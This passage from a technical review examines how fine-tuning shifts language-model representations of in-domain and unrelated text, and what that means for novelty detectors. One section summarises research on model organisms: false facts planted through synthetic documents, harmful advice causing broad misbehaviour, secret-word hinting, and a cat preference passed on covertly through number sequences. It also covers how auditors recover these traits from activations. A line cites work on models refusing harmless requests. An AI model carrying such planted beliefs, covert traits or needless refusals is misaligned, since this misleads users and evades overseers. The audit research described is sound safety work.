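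Tanwar and colleagues also found that the medical tuning vector was perpendicular to the ones for math and code. This is weak evidence of specialization, because unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. A change in weights also doesn't show which texts it will affect. Two models with perpendicular tuning vectors could both shift their representations of the same legal clause.

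### When other text changes as much

Representations of out-of-domain text can change a great deal if the model learns something that applies to all text. González-Márquez and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning MPNet on Reddit posts and measuring how well it grouped the abstracts of machine-learning papers. The nearest-neighbor score for the abstracts rose by 14.7 percentage points. Training on the abstracts themselves raised the score only 5.3 points more than training on Reddit posts, so the Reddit posts alone produced almost three-quarters of the gain from in-domain training.

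Their explanation is that pretraining had taught MPNet to represent individual tokens, not to summarize a whole text in one vector. Learning to summarize helps with every kind of text, and the model learned most of this skill within the first 100 training batches. The score depends on which texts are close together, so the higher score also means that the neighborhoods of these out-of-domain abstracts changed substantially. Merchant's tasks involved less of this general learning, or at least less of it showed up in BERT's representations of single tokens.

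*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing domains in larger models, and its results were mixed. It continued training several base models on about 27 billion tokens of text that emphasized math, code and science but also included general web pages and chat. It then used CKA to compare how each model represented Wikipedia, web pages from the C4 corpus, and grade-school math problems before and after this training. IBM's Granite changed most on the math problems, as Merchant's result would predict, but LLaMA-3.1 changed most on the web pages.

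The LLaMA result is only a partial exception, because the training mixture contained web pages, which made C4 partly in-domain. It still shows that the subject a developer wants to improve need not be the one whose representations change most. The amount of change also depends on the kind of training. When Runwal and colleagues then trained the same models with reinforcement learning, CKA stayed above 0.998 on all three kinds of text. Reinforcement learning altered only about 5% of the weights, whereas continued training had altered over 90%.

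### Traces of the tuning data in unrelated text

Very narrow fine-tuning can also change a model's representations of out-of-domain text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that narrowly trained models carry signs of their training subject even when they process random web text. The signs are clear enough for someone to work out the subject without seeing the tuning data.

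Their method starts with 10,000 texts from an ordinary pretraining corpus. They ran each text through the base and tuned models and took the vectors at the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each of the five positions *j*, they averaged the difference over all the texts:

*δ̄*ⱼ = average of ( *h*ⱼ(tuned) − *h*ⱼ(base) )

The result is the shift shared by the web texts at that position. To interpret it, Minder and colleagues inserted a scaled copy into the model while it processed a simple prompt, and recorded which words the model predicted. They also added a scaled copy to the tuned model's activations while it answered everyday requests.

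One model was trained on documents containing false facts about baking cakes. The shift in its representations yielded words including "Culinary", and adding the shift made the model answer a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with something like a baking manual. Another model was trained only on sequences of numbers, generated in a way that passed on a fondness for cats, and its shift still yielded "cat" and "kitty".

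Minder and colleagues examined 33 fine-tuned models built from seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, six on harmful advice that led to broader misbehavior, and six to give hints about a secret word. The last was the model trained to express a liking for cats. Across these groups, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words from the shift in representations were relevant to the training subject.

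GPT-5 then received the words and the altered answers, and could send five prompts to both the base and tuned models. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Without the information from the shift, it did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. For specific details, such as which false facts a model had learned, it succeeded 30% of the time with that information and 1% without it.

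These tests show that the shift contains information, but they use enlarged copies of it. In the altered answers, for example, Minder and colleagues used the largest scale at which the text stayed coherent. A separate test measured the shift at its natural size. In three small models, they replaced the part of each tuned activation that lay along the shift with the corresponding part from the base model, and left everything else alone. If *P* is the projection onto the direction of the shift, the new activation is

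*h*(new) = *P* *h*(base) + (*I* − *P*) *h*(tuned)

All three models became worse at predicting the tuning data, so the shift had been helping there. The Qwen and Llama models became better at predicting ordinary web text, so the shift had been harming those predictions. Gemma 3 1B became slightly worse at predicting web text, but replacing an unrelated direction had a similar effect. Minder and colleagues think Gemma's representations had moved so far from the base model's that swapping in any part of the old ones caused damage.

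The researchers interpret the shift as a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time, whatever the text is about. Training on more varied material should then weaken the shift. They tested this by adding different amounts of web text to 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Even 4,000 web texts made the traces much weaker, and with 40,000, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the fine-tuning subject.

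Adding web text also made the models learn the false facts less well. This effect was greatest in Llama 3.2 1B, where the traces had already fallen to the baseline with 4,000 web texts. In Qwen3 1.7B, some relevant words remained even with 80,000. The broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no detectable trace. The 33 models are therefore an extreme case, and fine-tuning on varied data should produce a weaker common shift.

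### How both findings can hold

Merchant and colleagues found that representations of Wikipedia text changed less than those of in-domain text, though they may still have changed somewhat. Minder and colleagues found a meaningful change in representations of web text but did not compare its size with the change for the tuning data. A small shift can still be easy to interpret if it always points in the same direction.

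Averaging over many texts reveals a shared shift that is hard to see in any one of them. Suppose fine-tuning moves every web text's representation by the same vector of length 1, plus an individual vector of length 5 that points in a random direction for each text. The shared vector accounts for only 1/26, or about 4%, of a typical text's squared movement. In the average over 10,000 texts, the shared vector keeps its length of 1, which is 20 times the length of what remains of the individual vectors, because they mostly cancel and leave a vector of length about 5/√10,000 = 0.05.

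RSA can miss a shift of this kind completely. Suppose all the texts' vectors have length 10, and fine-tuning adds to each the same vector of length 1, perpendicular to them all. A cosine of *c* between two texts becomes (100*c* + 1)/101, which is linear in *c*, so RSA stays at 1. Real vectors vary in length and won't be exactly perpendicular to the shift. But a direction for cake baking might be nearly perpendicular to the vectors of most web pages, which have little to do with baking. A high RSA on Wikipedia therefore doesn't rule out a common shift that reveals the training subject.

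The position of the tokens probably matters too. A generative model's representation of an opening "The" is the same whether a web page or a baking document follows, so a shift that helps with baking documents will affect both. Consistent with this, Minder and colleagues found that later positions, up to the 128th token, generally carried less information about the tuning data, though some remained. In BERT, every token's representation can draw on the whole input, so even the first one can reflect that the text is an ordinary Wikipedia sentence.

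The training also differed. The models with false facts learned to predict the text of documents that all shared one subject, so a constant bias towards that subject helped on every document. MNLI covers many subjects, and BERT is trained on it only to predict the final label. A constant bias towards one subject would not help BERT predict whether one sentence follows from another.

The clearest remaining gap is the lack of a matched comparison in a large model. Such a comparison would measure how much the representations of fine-tuning text and several kinds of out-of-domain text change, and would report the shift common to all texts separately from the changes specific to each text. Minder's replacement test comes closest, because it applied the same intervention to both kinds of text. In Gemma 3 1B, restoring the base model's values along the shift had a much larger effect than restoring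 them along an unrelated direction when the model processed fine-tuning data, but about the same effect when it processed web text.

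## Why training changes some inputs more than others

During fine-tuning, only the training examples determine how the weights change. The new weights change the representation of another input to the extent that this input uses the same weights in a similar way. This is the basic reason in-domain representations tend to change more than others. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proved a precise version of this for a very simple network and tested its predictions on image models. In the simple network, an input that has nothing in common with the training data keeps exactly the same representation. Language models are very different from this network, so the proof is more useful for explaining why the difference exists than for estimating its size.

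### Directions that receive no update

The simple network is a two-layer linear model. It multiplies the input *x*, a list of *d* numbers, by a matrix *B* to get *k* features, and then adds up the features with weights *v*:

*f*(*x*) = *v*ᵀ*Bx*

*B* stands for the pretrained network and *v* for the head. If the rows of *X* are the training inputs and *Y* lists their targets, the squared-error loss is ‖*XB*ᵀ*v* − *Y*‖². Gradient descent moves *B* in the direction

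2*v*(*Y* − *XB*ᵀ*v*)ᵀ*X*

Kumar and colleagues give the gradient as 2*v*(*Y* − *XBv*)ᵀ*X*. The actual gradient has the opposite sign, but the sign does not affect the argument.

The expression in brackets lists the model's errors on the training examples, so the update is a sum with one term per example. Each term is the example's error times *v* times the example's input. Multiplying the update by some other input *u* shows how it changes the features of *u*. Each term then contains the dot product *x*ᵢ · *u*, where *x*ᵢ is a training input. If *u* is at right angles to all the training inputs, every dot product is zero, and the features *Bu* stay the same however long training lasts.

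Most inputs are the sum of two parts, one a combination of training inputs and the other at right angles to all of them. Training changes the features of the first part but not the second. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. If training doubled all the features, halving the head's weights would compensate. But when features change along only some input directions, no single adjustment of the head works for every direction.

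### A worked example

Suppose each input has two numbers and the model computes one feature from them. The pretrained weights for that feature are *B* = (0.8, 0.6) and the correct head is *v* = 1, so the right answer is 0.8 for the input (1, 0) and 0.6 for the input (0, 1). The only training example is (1, 0) with target 0.8, and the head starts at 0.

Head-only training raises *v* to 1, where 0.8*v* equals 0.8. The model's output is then also correct for (0, 1), which was not in the training data.

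Full fine-tuning changes the head and *b*, the first number in *B*, at the same time. In gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, they change at the rates

d*v*/d*t* = 2*b*(0.8 − *vb*) and d*b*/d*t* = 2*v*(0.8 − *vb*)

The rate of change of *v*² is 2*v* times that of *v*, and the rate of change of *b*² is 2*b* times that of *b*. Both equal 4*vb*(0.8 − *vb*), so *b*² − *v*² stays at its starting value of 0.64. Training ends when *vb* = 0.8. The positive solution to these two equations is *b* = 1.087 and *v* = 0.736.

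| | Start | Head-only training | Full fine-tuning | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features *B* | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (1.087, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Head *v* | 0 | 1 | 0.736 | 1 |
| Prediction for (1, 0) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Prediction for (0, 1) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.6 |

Both methods fit the training example exactly, but full fine-tuning does so partly by enlarging the feature to 1.087, so the head stops growing at 0.736. A head of that size is too small for the feature that stayed at 0.6.

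The same relation holds for larger models, where gradient flow never changes the matrix *vv*ᵀ − *BB*ᵀ. With a single feature, this matrix is the squared head minus the squared length of *B*. In the example, it starts at 0 − (0.64 + 0.36) = −1 and ends at 0.542 − (1.182 + 0.36) = −1. The head therefore can't grow unless the features grow too, and the features can only grow along directions in the training data.

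This distortion would help a novelty detector. Training changes the features of the two inputs from 0.8 and 0.6 to 1.087 and 0.6, which more than doubles the gap between them. The unfamiliar input is then easier to recognize as unfamiliar, even though the model's prediction for it is worse than after head-only training.

### Why stopping early doesn't help

In the example, stopping training sooner would increase the error on (0, 1). The prediction for that input is 0.6*v*, and *v* rises from 0 to 0.736 during training, so the error is smallest at the end and overtraining can't be its cause. To predict (0, 1) correctly, *v* would have to reach 1. Since *b*² − *v*² stays at 0.64, *b* would then be √1.64 ≈ 1.28. No point on the path gets both inputs right, because the model would then output 1.28 for the training input instead of 0.8.

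The theorem of Kumar and colleagues extends this dilemma to many features and many training examples. At every moment of fine-tuning, the OOD error *L* satisfies

√*L* ≥ √*σ* × [ (*c* / √*k*) × min(*φ*, *φ*² / ‖*w*‖) / (1 + ‖*w*‖)² − *ε* ]

The symbols mean the following:

- *σ* is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of *xx*ᵀ over the OOD inputs. It measures how much these inputs vary in the direction where they vary least.
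- *c* is the cosine of the largest angle between the input directions that the pretrained features use and the directions missing from the training data.
- *φ*² = |(*v*₀ · *v*\*)² − (*v*\* · *v*\*)²| measures how far the starting head *v*₀ is from the ideal head *v*\*.
- *w* is the true set of weights from input to output.
- *ε* is the distance between the pretrained features and ideal ones.

In words, the error can't fall below a floor, and the floor is higher when the head starts out badly aligned and when the features rely more on directions that the training data lacks. In the worked example, *c* is 0.6, *φ* and ‖*w*‖ are 1, and *ε* is 0. If the OOD inputs vary equally in all directions with *σ* = 1, the floor is 0.6/4 = 0.15. The actual value of √*L* at the end of training is 0.158, so the bound is nearly tight. (The theorem formally needs one more input dimension than the example has,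 but adding one that the features ignore changes none of these numbers.)

The proof assumes a linear network, squared-error loss, and training by gradient flow. It also assumes that the training inputs span fewer than *d* − *k* dimensions, while the OOD inputs vary in every direction. The pretrained features must also be good, because a large *ε* makes the right-hand side negative, so the bound holds trivially. Under similar conditions, Kumar and colleagues show that as the pretrained features approach the ideal, the OOD error of head-only training becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning. When the features are imperfect, full fine-tuning has the lower in-distribution error, because it can correct them where it has training data.

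Even under these assumptions, the theorem guarantees only that there is an error along at least one direction outside the training data. Kumar and colleagues suspect that there is an error along every such direction, but they couldn't prove it.

### Tests on images

Kumar and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with head-only training on ten distribution shifts in image classification. In one, the model learned to recognize objects in sketches and then had to recognize them in photographs, paintings and clip art. In another, called Living-17, it learned the category "bear" from black bears and sloth bears and then had to classify brown bears and polar bears. None of the ten shifts introduced new classes.

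Full fine-tuning was about 2 points more accurate in-distribution (85.1% against 82.9%) and about 7 points less accurate OOD (59.3% against 66.2%). The OOD gap varied widely, from 18 to 24 points on three shifts to an average of only about one point over the other seven. Full fine-tuning was more accurate on two of those seven, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose creators designed them to closely replicate the original test data. This fits the theory, which applies only when the shift is large.

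Early stopping didn't close the gap here either. When Kumar and colleagues used OOD data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, which a developer normally couldn't do, the accuracy of full fine-tuning rose to 61.3%, but head-only training tuned the same way reached 67.1%. The exception was FMoW, a satellite image dataset with training data from North America and test data from Africa and Europe, where full fine-tuning did better.

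Measuring how far the features moved tests the mechanism more directly. On Living-17, the average distance between an image's features before and after fine-tuning was 0.0188 for in-distribution images and 0.0167 for OOD images. The difference is real, since the uncertainty was only about 0.0001, but modest, since in-distribution images moved just 13% further. They moved 17% further on Entity-30, a similar benchmark with broader categories, and 30% further on the sketches. On FMoW, however, the OOD images moved 15% further.

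In the linear model, training doesn't change the representation of an input at right angles to the training data. The representations of polar bear images moved almost as far as those of black bear images, presumably because the two kinds of image share most of the features the network detects. The distances also include any shift common to all images, which would make the two averages more similar. So the results support the direction of the prediction in most cases, but the clean split between directions that change and directions that don't comes from the simplified model.

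### Training the head first

If a badly aligned head causes the distortion, training the head first should prevent much of it. Kumar and colleagues tested this two-stage method, which they call LP-FT (linear probing then fine-tuning). In the worked example, head-only training brings *v* to 1 and the error to zero, so full fine-tuning leaves the features unchanged. If head-only training stopped at *v* = 0.9, full fine-tuning would end with *b* = 0.848 and predict 0.57 for (0, 1). That is much closer to the correct 0.6 than the 0.44 it predicts when the head starts at zero.

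On the image benchmarks, LP-FT had the best average accuracy both in-distribution (85.7%) and OOD (68.9%). On Living-17, features moved by 0.0011 for in-distribution images and 0.0009 for OOD images, less than a tenth as far as under ordinary fine-tuning. Versions of the same idea that need less compute also helped. For example, a learning rate ten times higher for the head lets the head settle before the features have moved much. OOD accuracy on Living-17 was 77.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, 80.4% with the higher head learning rate, and 82.6% with LP-FT.

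Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, found another reason why LP-FT changes features less. Head-only training makes the head's weights much larger. In their tests with RoBERTa on Amazon reviews, the head's norm rose from about 1 to 120. When the head is large, a small change in the features changes the output a lot, so the features can change less while the model fits the data. To check this, they rescaled the head before full fine-tuning, and larger heads led to smaller feature changes in almost every case.

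On the Amazon reviews themselves, features moved by 19.4 under ordinary fine-tuning and 2.3 under LP-FT. But the learning rates were chosen by validation accuracy, and LP-FT's was ten times lower, which must account for some of the reduction. The smaller movement also doesn't show whether LP-FT makes a text novelty detector better or worse.

### From linear models to language models

In the linear model, what matters is the dot product between a new input and each training input. A real network needs a more general measure of overlap. Tomihari and Sato use the neural tangent kernel, which compares how two inputs' features respond to small changes in the weights. If φ(*x*) is the feature vector of text *x*, fine-tuning changes it by approximately

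*η* Σᵢ *Θ*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) *V*ᵀ*δ*ᵢ

Here *η* is the learning rate, *V* is the initial head, and *δ*ᵢ is the error on training text *i*, the correct label minus the predicted probabilities. The kernel *Θ*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) is large when a weight change that moves the features of *x*ᵢ also moves those of *x*. For a linear feature extractor, the kernel reduces to the dot product *x* · *x*ᵢ, which recovers Kumar and colleagues' result. The formula assumes the weights change only slightly, so it is more accurate early in training than late.

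*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, uses a similar formula for generative models and credits it to Ren and Sutherland. The formula describes how training on one prompt changes the next-token probabilities for another, and a kernel between the two prompts again determines the size of the change. The idea therefore doesn't require a classification head.

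A language model's kernel between two texts will rarely be zero, because the same weight matrices process every token, and even texts about unrelated subjects share grammar, punctuation and common words. Their vectors may also be nearly parallel. Before fine-tuning, the RoBERTa feature vectors that Tomihari and Sato measured had a cosine similarity of 0.996 with one another, both on the Amazon reviews and on Dynasent, a different sentiment benchmark. These are the vectors that enter the head, but vectors in other layers may be less alike.

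Near-parallel vectors don't mean that all texts change equally, because the training examples can cancel one another out. Suppose two training texts enter a layer as (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine of 0.98. One is a positive review and the other a negative one, so their errors push the layer's output in opposite directions. The change for a text *h* is then proportional to

(10, 1) · *h* − (10, −1) · *h*

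The result is 2 for the training text (10, 1), 1 for a new text (10, 0.5) and 0 for a new text (10, 0). The 10 that all the texts share cancels out, so the result depends on how much a text resembles the training texts on the feature that separates the classes.

If both training texts push in the same direction, the two dot products instead add up to 200 for all three texts, so every text shifts by the same amount. Training on documents that all share one subject is closer to this case, which may be why it produces a common shift even in unrelated web text. In a classification task with balanced labels, the errors come closer to canceling.

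After full fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, RoBERTa's features again moved only slightly more on Amazon text (19.4) than on Dynasent (18.0), a difference of 8%. With LoRA, they moved by 11.6 and 7.5, a difference of more than 50%. In their linear analysis, Tomihari and Sato prove that the part of the kernel due to feature changes is approximately the same under LoRA as under full fine-tuning, apart from a constant factor. That factor would explain why LoRA moves features less overall, but not why it moves them so much more unevenly. These results come from one pair of datasets and one small model, so the pattern needs checking on others.

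The accuracy results on text differ from those on images. Tomihari and Sato trained models on Amazon reviews and tested them on three other sentiment datasets, including tweets (SemEval) and film reviews (SST-5).

| Method | Amazon (in-domain) | Dynasent | SemEval | SST-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 83.0% | 42.7% | 50.0% | 56.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 88.7% | 44.3% | 52.2% | 72.5% |
| LoRA | 86.1% | 46.7% | 55.3% | 72.9% |
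| LP-FT | 88.9% | 45.4% | 52.0% | 73.8% |

Full fine-tuning beat head-only training on every OOD dataset, by almost 16 points on the film reviews. LP-FT was within about a point of full fine-tuning everywhere, a difference no larger than the typical variation between runs. These experiments therefore did not reproduce the image result that full fine-tuning lowers accuracy under a large shift.

The theorem only applies when the pretrained features are good, so this result doesn't refute it. Kumar and colleagues saw the same reversal on Living-17 when they started from a weaker image model. Full fine-tuning then reached 71% OOD accuracy, and head-only training reached 66%. Like MPNet, RoBERTa may be poor at summarizing a whole text in one vector before fine-tuning. If so, fine-tuning helps more by improving the features than it hurts by distorting them.

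The theorem's other condition, a head that starts far from the ideal one, also fits some language models badly. A generative model that learns to answer "positive" or "negative" keeps its pretrained output layer, which already connects those words to favorable and unfavorable text. So *φ* should be smaller, and so should the lower bound on the error. The argument about overlap between inputs still holds, because it doesn't depend on where the head starts.

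### When layers amplify unfamiliar text

In the linear model, the same matrix acts on every input, but a transformer's nonlinear layers can act quite differently on two kinds of text. A small change in an early layer could therefore grow as it passes through the network for one kind of text and not for the other.

In *TAPIOCA*, Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026) measured such a difference in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had fine-tuned on math problems. For each layer, they collected the vectors going in and coming out and found the matrix *W* that best predicted the output from the input. They computed the gain for an input vector *x* as ‖*Wx*‖ / ‖*x*‖, which is above 1 when the matrix lengthens the vector. At layer 3, the median gain was 1.22 on math questions from MMLU and 8.49 on MMLU questions about religion, which are much less like the training data. The layer's changes were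 spread over many directions on the math questions, but almost all the change on the religion questions lay along a single direction, and the gain exceeded 100 for some tokens in those questions.

A gain of this size could reverse the usual order, so that the text that changed less before the layer changes more after it. For example, fine-tuning might change the vector entering layer 3 by 0.1 for a math question and by only 0.05 for a religion question. If the matrices fitted to the two kinds of text multiply these differences by their median gains, the differences leaving the layer are 0.12 for math and 0.42 for religion. This would happen only if the difference lies along the direction that the layer amplifies. Sharma and colleagues didn't test this, since they compared vectors within one model and not between the base and tuned models.

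They also don't report the gains for the untuned Llama, so the amplification at layer 3 may have been there before the math training rather than resulting from it. A least-squares fit also gives the most weight to the largest outputs, so a few tokens with extreme values could inflate the estimated gain for ordinary ones. The effect isn't general across layers either, since the median gain on the religion questions was 1.09 at layer 25.

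A broader measurement gives some support to the idea that the vectors for unfamiliar text end up more spread out. Sharma and colleagues computed the distance from the last token's vector to the earlier ones in each prompt. From about layer 14 on, these distances were larger for MMLU questions than for MATH500, a set of math problems that served as the in-distribution test. Removing five layers brought the MMLU distances closer to the MATH500 ones and raised MMLU accuracy from 36.7% to 44.1%. No layer removal tested improved accuracy on MATH500. However, the fine-tuning data included the MATH500 problems, repeated ten times, so the comparison is partly between memorized and new questions.

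Their experiments with small transformers, trained to continue a linear function from a few example points, show that the effect can also go the other way. A model trained on functions with coefficients between −1 and 1 spread its vectors too far apart when the coefficients were between 1 and 2. Another model, trained on coefficients between 1 and 2, placed its vectors too close together when they were between −1 and 1.

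## How class clusters replace a domain cluster

Fine-tuning a classifier changes which texts lie close together, and a novelty detector depends more on these distances between texts than on how far each text moved. In RoBERTa, one pass through the training data splits the single cluster of 20 Newsgroups posts into one cluster per topic, with the clusters almost at right angles to one another.

### The angles between and within classes

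Uppaal and colleagues measured dispersion, the average angle between the centres (centroids) of two classes, and compactness, the average angle between a text's vector and the centre of its own class. A lower compactness value means a tighter class. The table gives both, in degrees, for RoBERTa before fine-tuning and after one epoch (one pass through the data) with the cross-entropy loss.

| Dataset | Between centres, before | Between centres, after | Text to own centre, before | Text to own centre, after |
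|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 1.5 | 91.0 | 4.3 | 19.6 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.6 | 87.0 | 6.1 | 21.8 |
| NewsCategory articles | 3.1 | 88.7 | 9.2 | 33.9 |

Fine-tuning made the newsgroup classes more than four times wider, but it increased the angles between their centres sixtyfold. The ratio of the distance between centres to a typical post's distance from its own centre therefore rose from about a third to more than four.

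Much of the growth in both angles comes from the loss of a component that the nearly parallel untuned vectors all shared. If *K* class centres are scaled to length 1 and their average cosine is *c*, the squared length of their mean is

(1 + (*K* − 1)*c*) / *K*

For twenty centres, this is 99.97% of the maximum at an average angle of 1.5 degrees and only about 3% at 91 degrees.

An angle of 91 degrees is therefore weak evidence of separation by itself. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, points out that subtracting the overall mean from any *K* class centres gives an average cosine of exactly −1/(*K* − 1) if the resulting vectors have equal lengths. For twenty classes, that cosine corresponds to an angle of 93 degrees. Centring the untuned RoBERTa's vectors would therefore raise its dispersion from 1.5 degrees to about 93 without any training.

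The within-class angle is the better evidence. If the untuned vectors have length 1, centres 1.5 degrees apart lie about 0.0182 from their overall mean, and a typical post lies about 0.0756 from its topic's centre. After subtracting the overall mean, the angle between the post and its topic's centre would be arctan(0.0756/0.0182), or about 76 degrees. In the tuned model the angle is about 20 degrees, with or without this subtraction. Tuning therefore makes the classes much narrower when measured from the overall mean, even though they become wider when measured from the origin. By the same rough calculation, a post's topic accounts for about 5% of its squared distance from the overall mean before tuning and almost 90% afterwards.

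The classes move apart mostly in the first epoch, and then each class tightens. Uppaal and colleagues found that the average angle between a newsgroup post and the centre of its class fell from 24.3 degrees after the first epoch to 14.3 after the tenth, while accuracy rose by about 7 points. The table above gives 19.6 degrees for the first epoch, so differences of a few degrees mean little. The average angle between centres hardly grew after the first epoch because it was already close to 93 degrees, the maximum possible average for twenty directions.

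The centres of two classes can be up to 180 degrees apart. On the film reviews, the angle between them continued to grow, from 87 degrees to 130. With a supervised contrastive loss, which directly rewards placing texts with the same label together, that angle reached 168 degrees and the within-class angle fell to 4.2 degrees.

### Labels that were already separate

Fine-tuning pushes classes apart even when a linear classifier could already separate them. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, grouped vectors into non-overlapping clusters, each with a single label. They measured the distance between two clusters as the width of the widest empty strip between them.

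In a two-layer BERT, questions of 50 types formed 399 clusters before fine-tuning and 51 afterwards. In the standard 12-layer BERT, on four tasks that label words or pairs of words, each label already had a single cluster of its own before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning still increased the distance from each label's cluster to the nearest other one.

Zhou and Srikumar find this surprising, since the representations did not need to change. But a wider gap between classes can lower the cross-entropy loss. With two classes, the loss is 0.127 when the correct class scores 2 higher than the other and 0.0025 when it scores 6 higher.

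Fine-tuning can move the same classes apart or closer together, depending on the task. Zhou and Srikumar took 40 labels for the function of a preposition, such as whether "in" marks a place or a time. Training on these labels increased the distance to the nearest other label for all 40, by 5.29 on average. Training on part-of-speech tagging, which puts all prepositions in one group, reduced it for all 40, by 1.68 on average. A classifier for the 40 labels was 83.2% accurate when trained on vectors from the part-of-speech model, compared with 87.8% on vectors from the untuned model.

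Fine-tuning can therefore shrink a distinction that its labels don't use. The labels usually don't depend on the difference between familiar and foreign text, because all the training text is familiar. But Zhou and Srikumar didn't test foreign text. Training on part-of-speech tagging also rewards merging the prepositions, whereas training a topic classifier doesn't reward merging foreign text with the training data.

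Fine-tuning also preserves much of the original arrangement. In the 12-layer BERT, the distances between labels before and after fine-tuning had a correlation above 0.5, even in the upper layers. However, the training and test data matched less closely after fine-tuning. In a smaller BERT, the correlation between the preposition labels' distances in the two sets fell from 0.82 to 0.44. A detector fitted to training texts may therefore overestimate how unusual new in-domain texts are, which is a reason to set its threshold on texts held out from training.

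### How close this comes to neural collapse

If training continues long enough, a classifier's last-layer vectors can approach a simple limiting arrangement, which researchers call neural collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists its four properties:

- The vectors in each class converge to the class centre.
- Measured from the overall mean, the centres become equally long and equally far apart in angle.
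- The classifier's weights for each class line up with that class's centre.
- The classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest centre.

The theory expects this only under certain conditions, including classes of equal size and consistent labels.

A fine-tuned RoBERTa can come fairly close to neural collapse. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) trained one to recognise 150 kinds of request to a digital assistant. The class centres had an average length of 19.75, with a standard deviation of only 0.23. The average cosine was 0 between two centres and 0.96, an angle of 16 degrees, between a request and its own centre. Right angles are common in 768 dimensions, so the equal lengths and tight classes are better evidence. They didn't describe the result as neural collapse.

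A later test on BERT found no collapse, but it measured something different. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, fine-tuned BERT to detect toxic comments and to judge sentence pairs from MNLI. They tracked

NC₁ = (1/*K*) tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

where Σ_W is the covariance within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class centres and † marks a pseudo-inverse. In one dimension with two classes, this is half the ratio of the variance within classes to the variance between them. Full collapse would bring it to zero. It fell in the first few epochs and then levelled off, even when training ran for more than three times the usual number of steps.

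Hill and colleagues computed NC₁ from vectors of 168,960 numbers for the comments and 98,304 for the sentence pairs. These lengths are 220 and 128 times BERT's width of 768, so the vectors were apparently made by joining those of all the tokens. The classifier normally uses a single vector, and training directly pushes only that vector to collapse. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the tight classes in RoBERTa.

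Collapse can interfere with next-token prediction. Abrahao grouped the late-layer vectors of 14 pretrained generative models by next token. In 13 of them, 79% to 91% of the variance was among vectors with the same next token. Abrahao argues that this variance holds information about the context, and proves for a simplified two-token case that the vectors must stay spread out if the choice of token depends on context. By contrast, a topic classifier only has to output the topic, so it can discard most other differences between posts on the same topic.

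### Clusters in generative models, and tuning without labels

Generative models can also regroup texts by answer when fine-tuning teaches them a fixed set of answers. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. After fine-tuning, the clusters in the later layers matched the answer letter, A to D, more closely. A question from an unfamiliar subject also has an answer from A to D, so it could fall into one of these clusters.

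In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) found fewer clusters after fine-tuning models of about 7 billion parameters. For one model, OLMo-7B, they also calculated the share of a prompt's 300 nearest neighbors that came from the same dataset as the prompt. Fine-tuning on MathInstruct, a set of math problems, lowered this share for every dataset except MathInstruct and another math set. The other datasets became more mixed, but this doesn't mean they became hard to distinguish from the math problems.

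Fine-tuning can change the local arrangement of in-domain text even without class labels. *Less is More* (2025) describes a RoBERTa model fine-tuned to fill in masked words in 10,000 examples from a collection of dialogues. The local dimension at a token's vector is roughly the number of independent directions in which nearby vectors vary. After fine-tuning, the average estimated local dimension fell by 1.19 standard deviations on new dialogues from the same collection, but changed by 0.1 or less on Wikipedia and Reddit text.

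### Two ways to score novelty

A detector turns the arrangement of the vectors into a novelty score. The two standard scores both measure distance from the training texts. The Mahalanobis score uses the class centres:

*S*(*x*) = min over classes *c* of (*h*(*x*) − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h*(*x*) − *μ*_c)

Here *h*(*x*) is the text's vector, *μ*_c is the centre of class *c*, and Σ is the covariance of the training vectors around their own class centres. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes distance count more in directions where the classes are narrow. If a class has a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a text 2 units from the centre scores 1 if it lies along the first direction and 16 if it lies along the second.

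The nearest-neighbor score needs no class labels and no assumption about the shape of the clusters. Uppaal and colleagues scale every vector to length 1 and calculate

*S*(*x*) = ‖*z* − *z*_k‖

where *z* is the scaled vector of the new text and *z*_k is that of its *k*-th nearest training text. With either score, the developer sets a threshold that 95% of in-distribution texts fall below, and the detector flags anything above it.

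The effect of *k* on detection is indirect evidence of class clusters. Uppaal and colleagues got the best detection with *k* = 1. In the fine-tuned models, detection stayed strong until *k* reached the size of a newsgroup class, between 400 and 600 posts, and then got worse. Beyond that size, even an in-domain post's *k*-th neighbor belongs to a different class, so in-domain and out-of-domain texts both get high scores. Detection did not drop this way in the untuned model, where all the posts form one large cluster.

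### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a model represents each text by two numbers. Before fine-tuning, the training texts form one Gaussian cluster centred on (0, 0), with a variance of 1 in every direction. The Mahalanobis score is then the ordinary squared distance from the centre. 95% of the training texts score below 5.99, so the developer uses that as the threshold. An out-of-domain text at (0, 6) scores 0² + 6² = 36, so the detector flags it.

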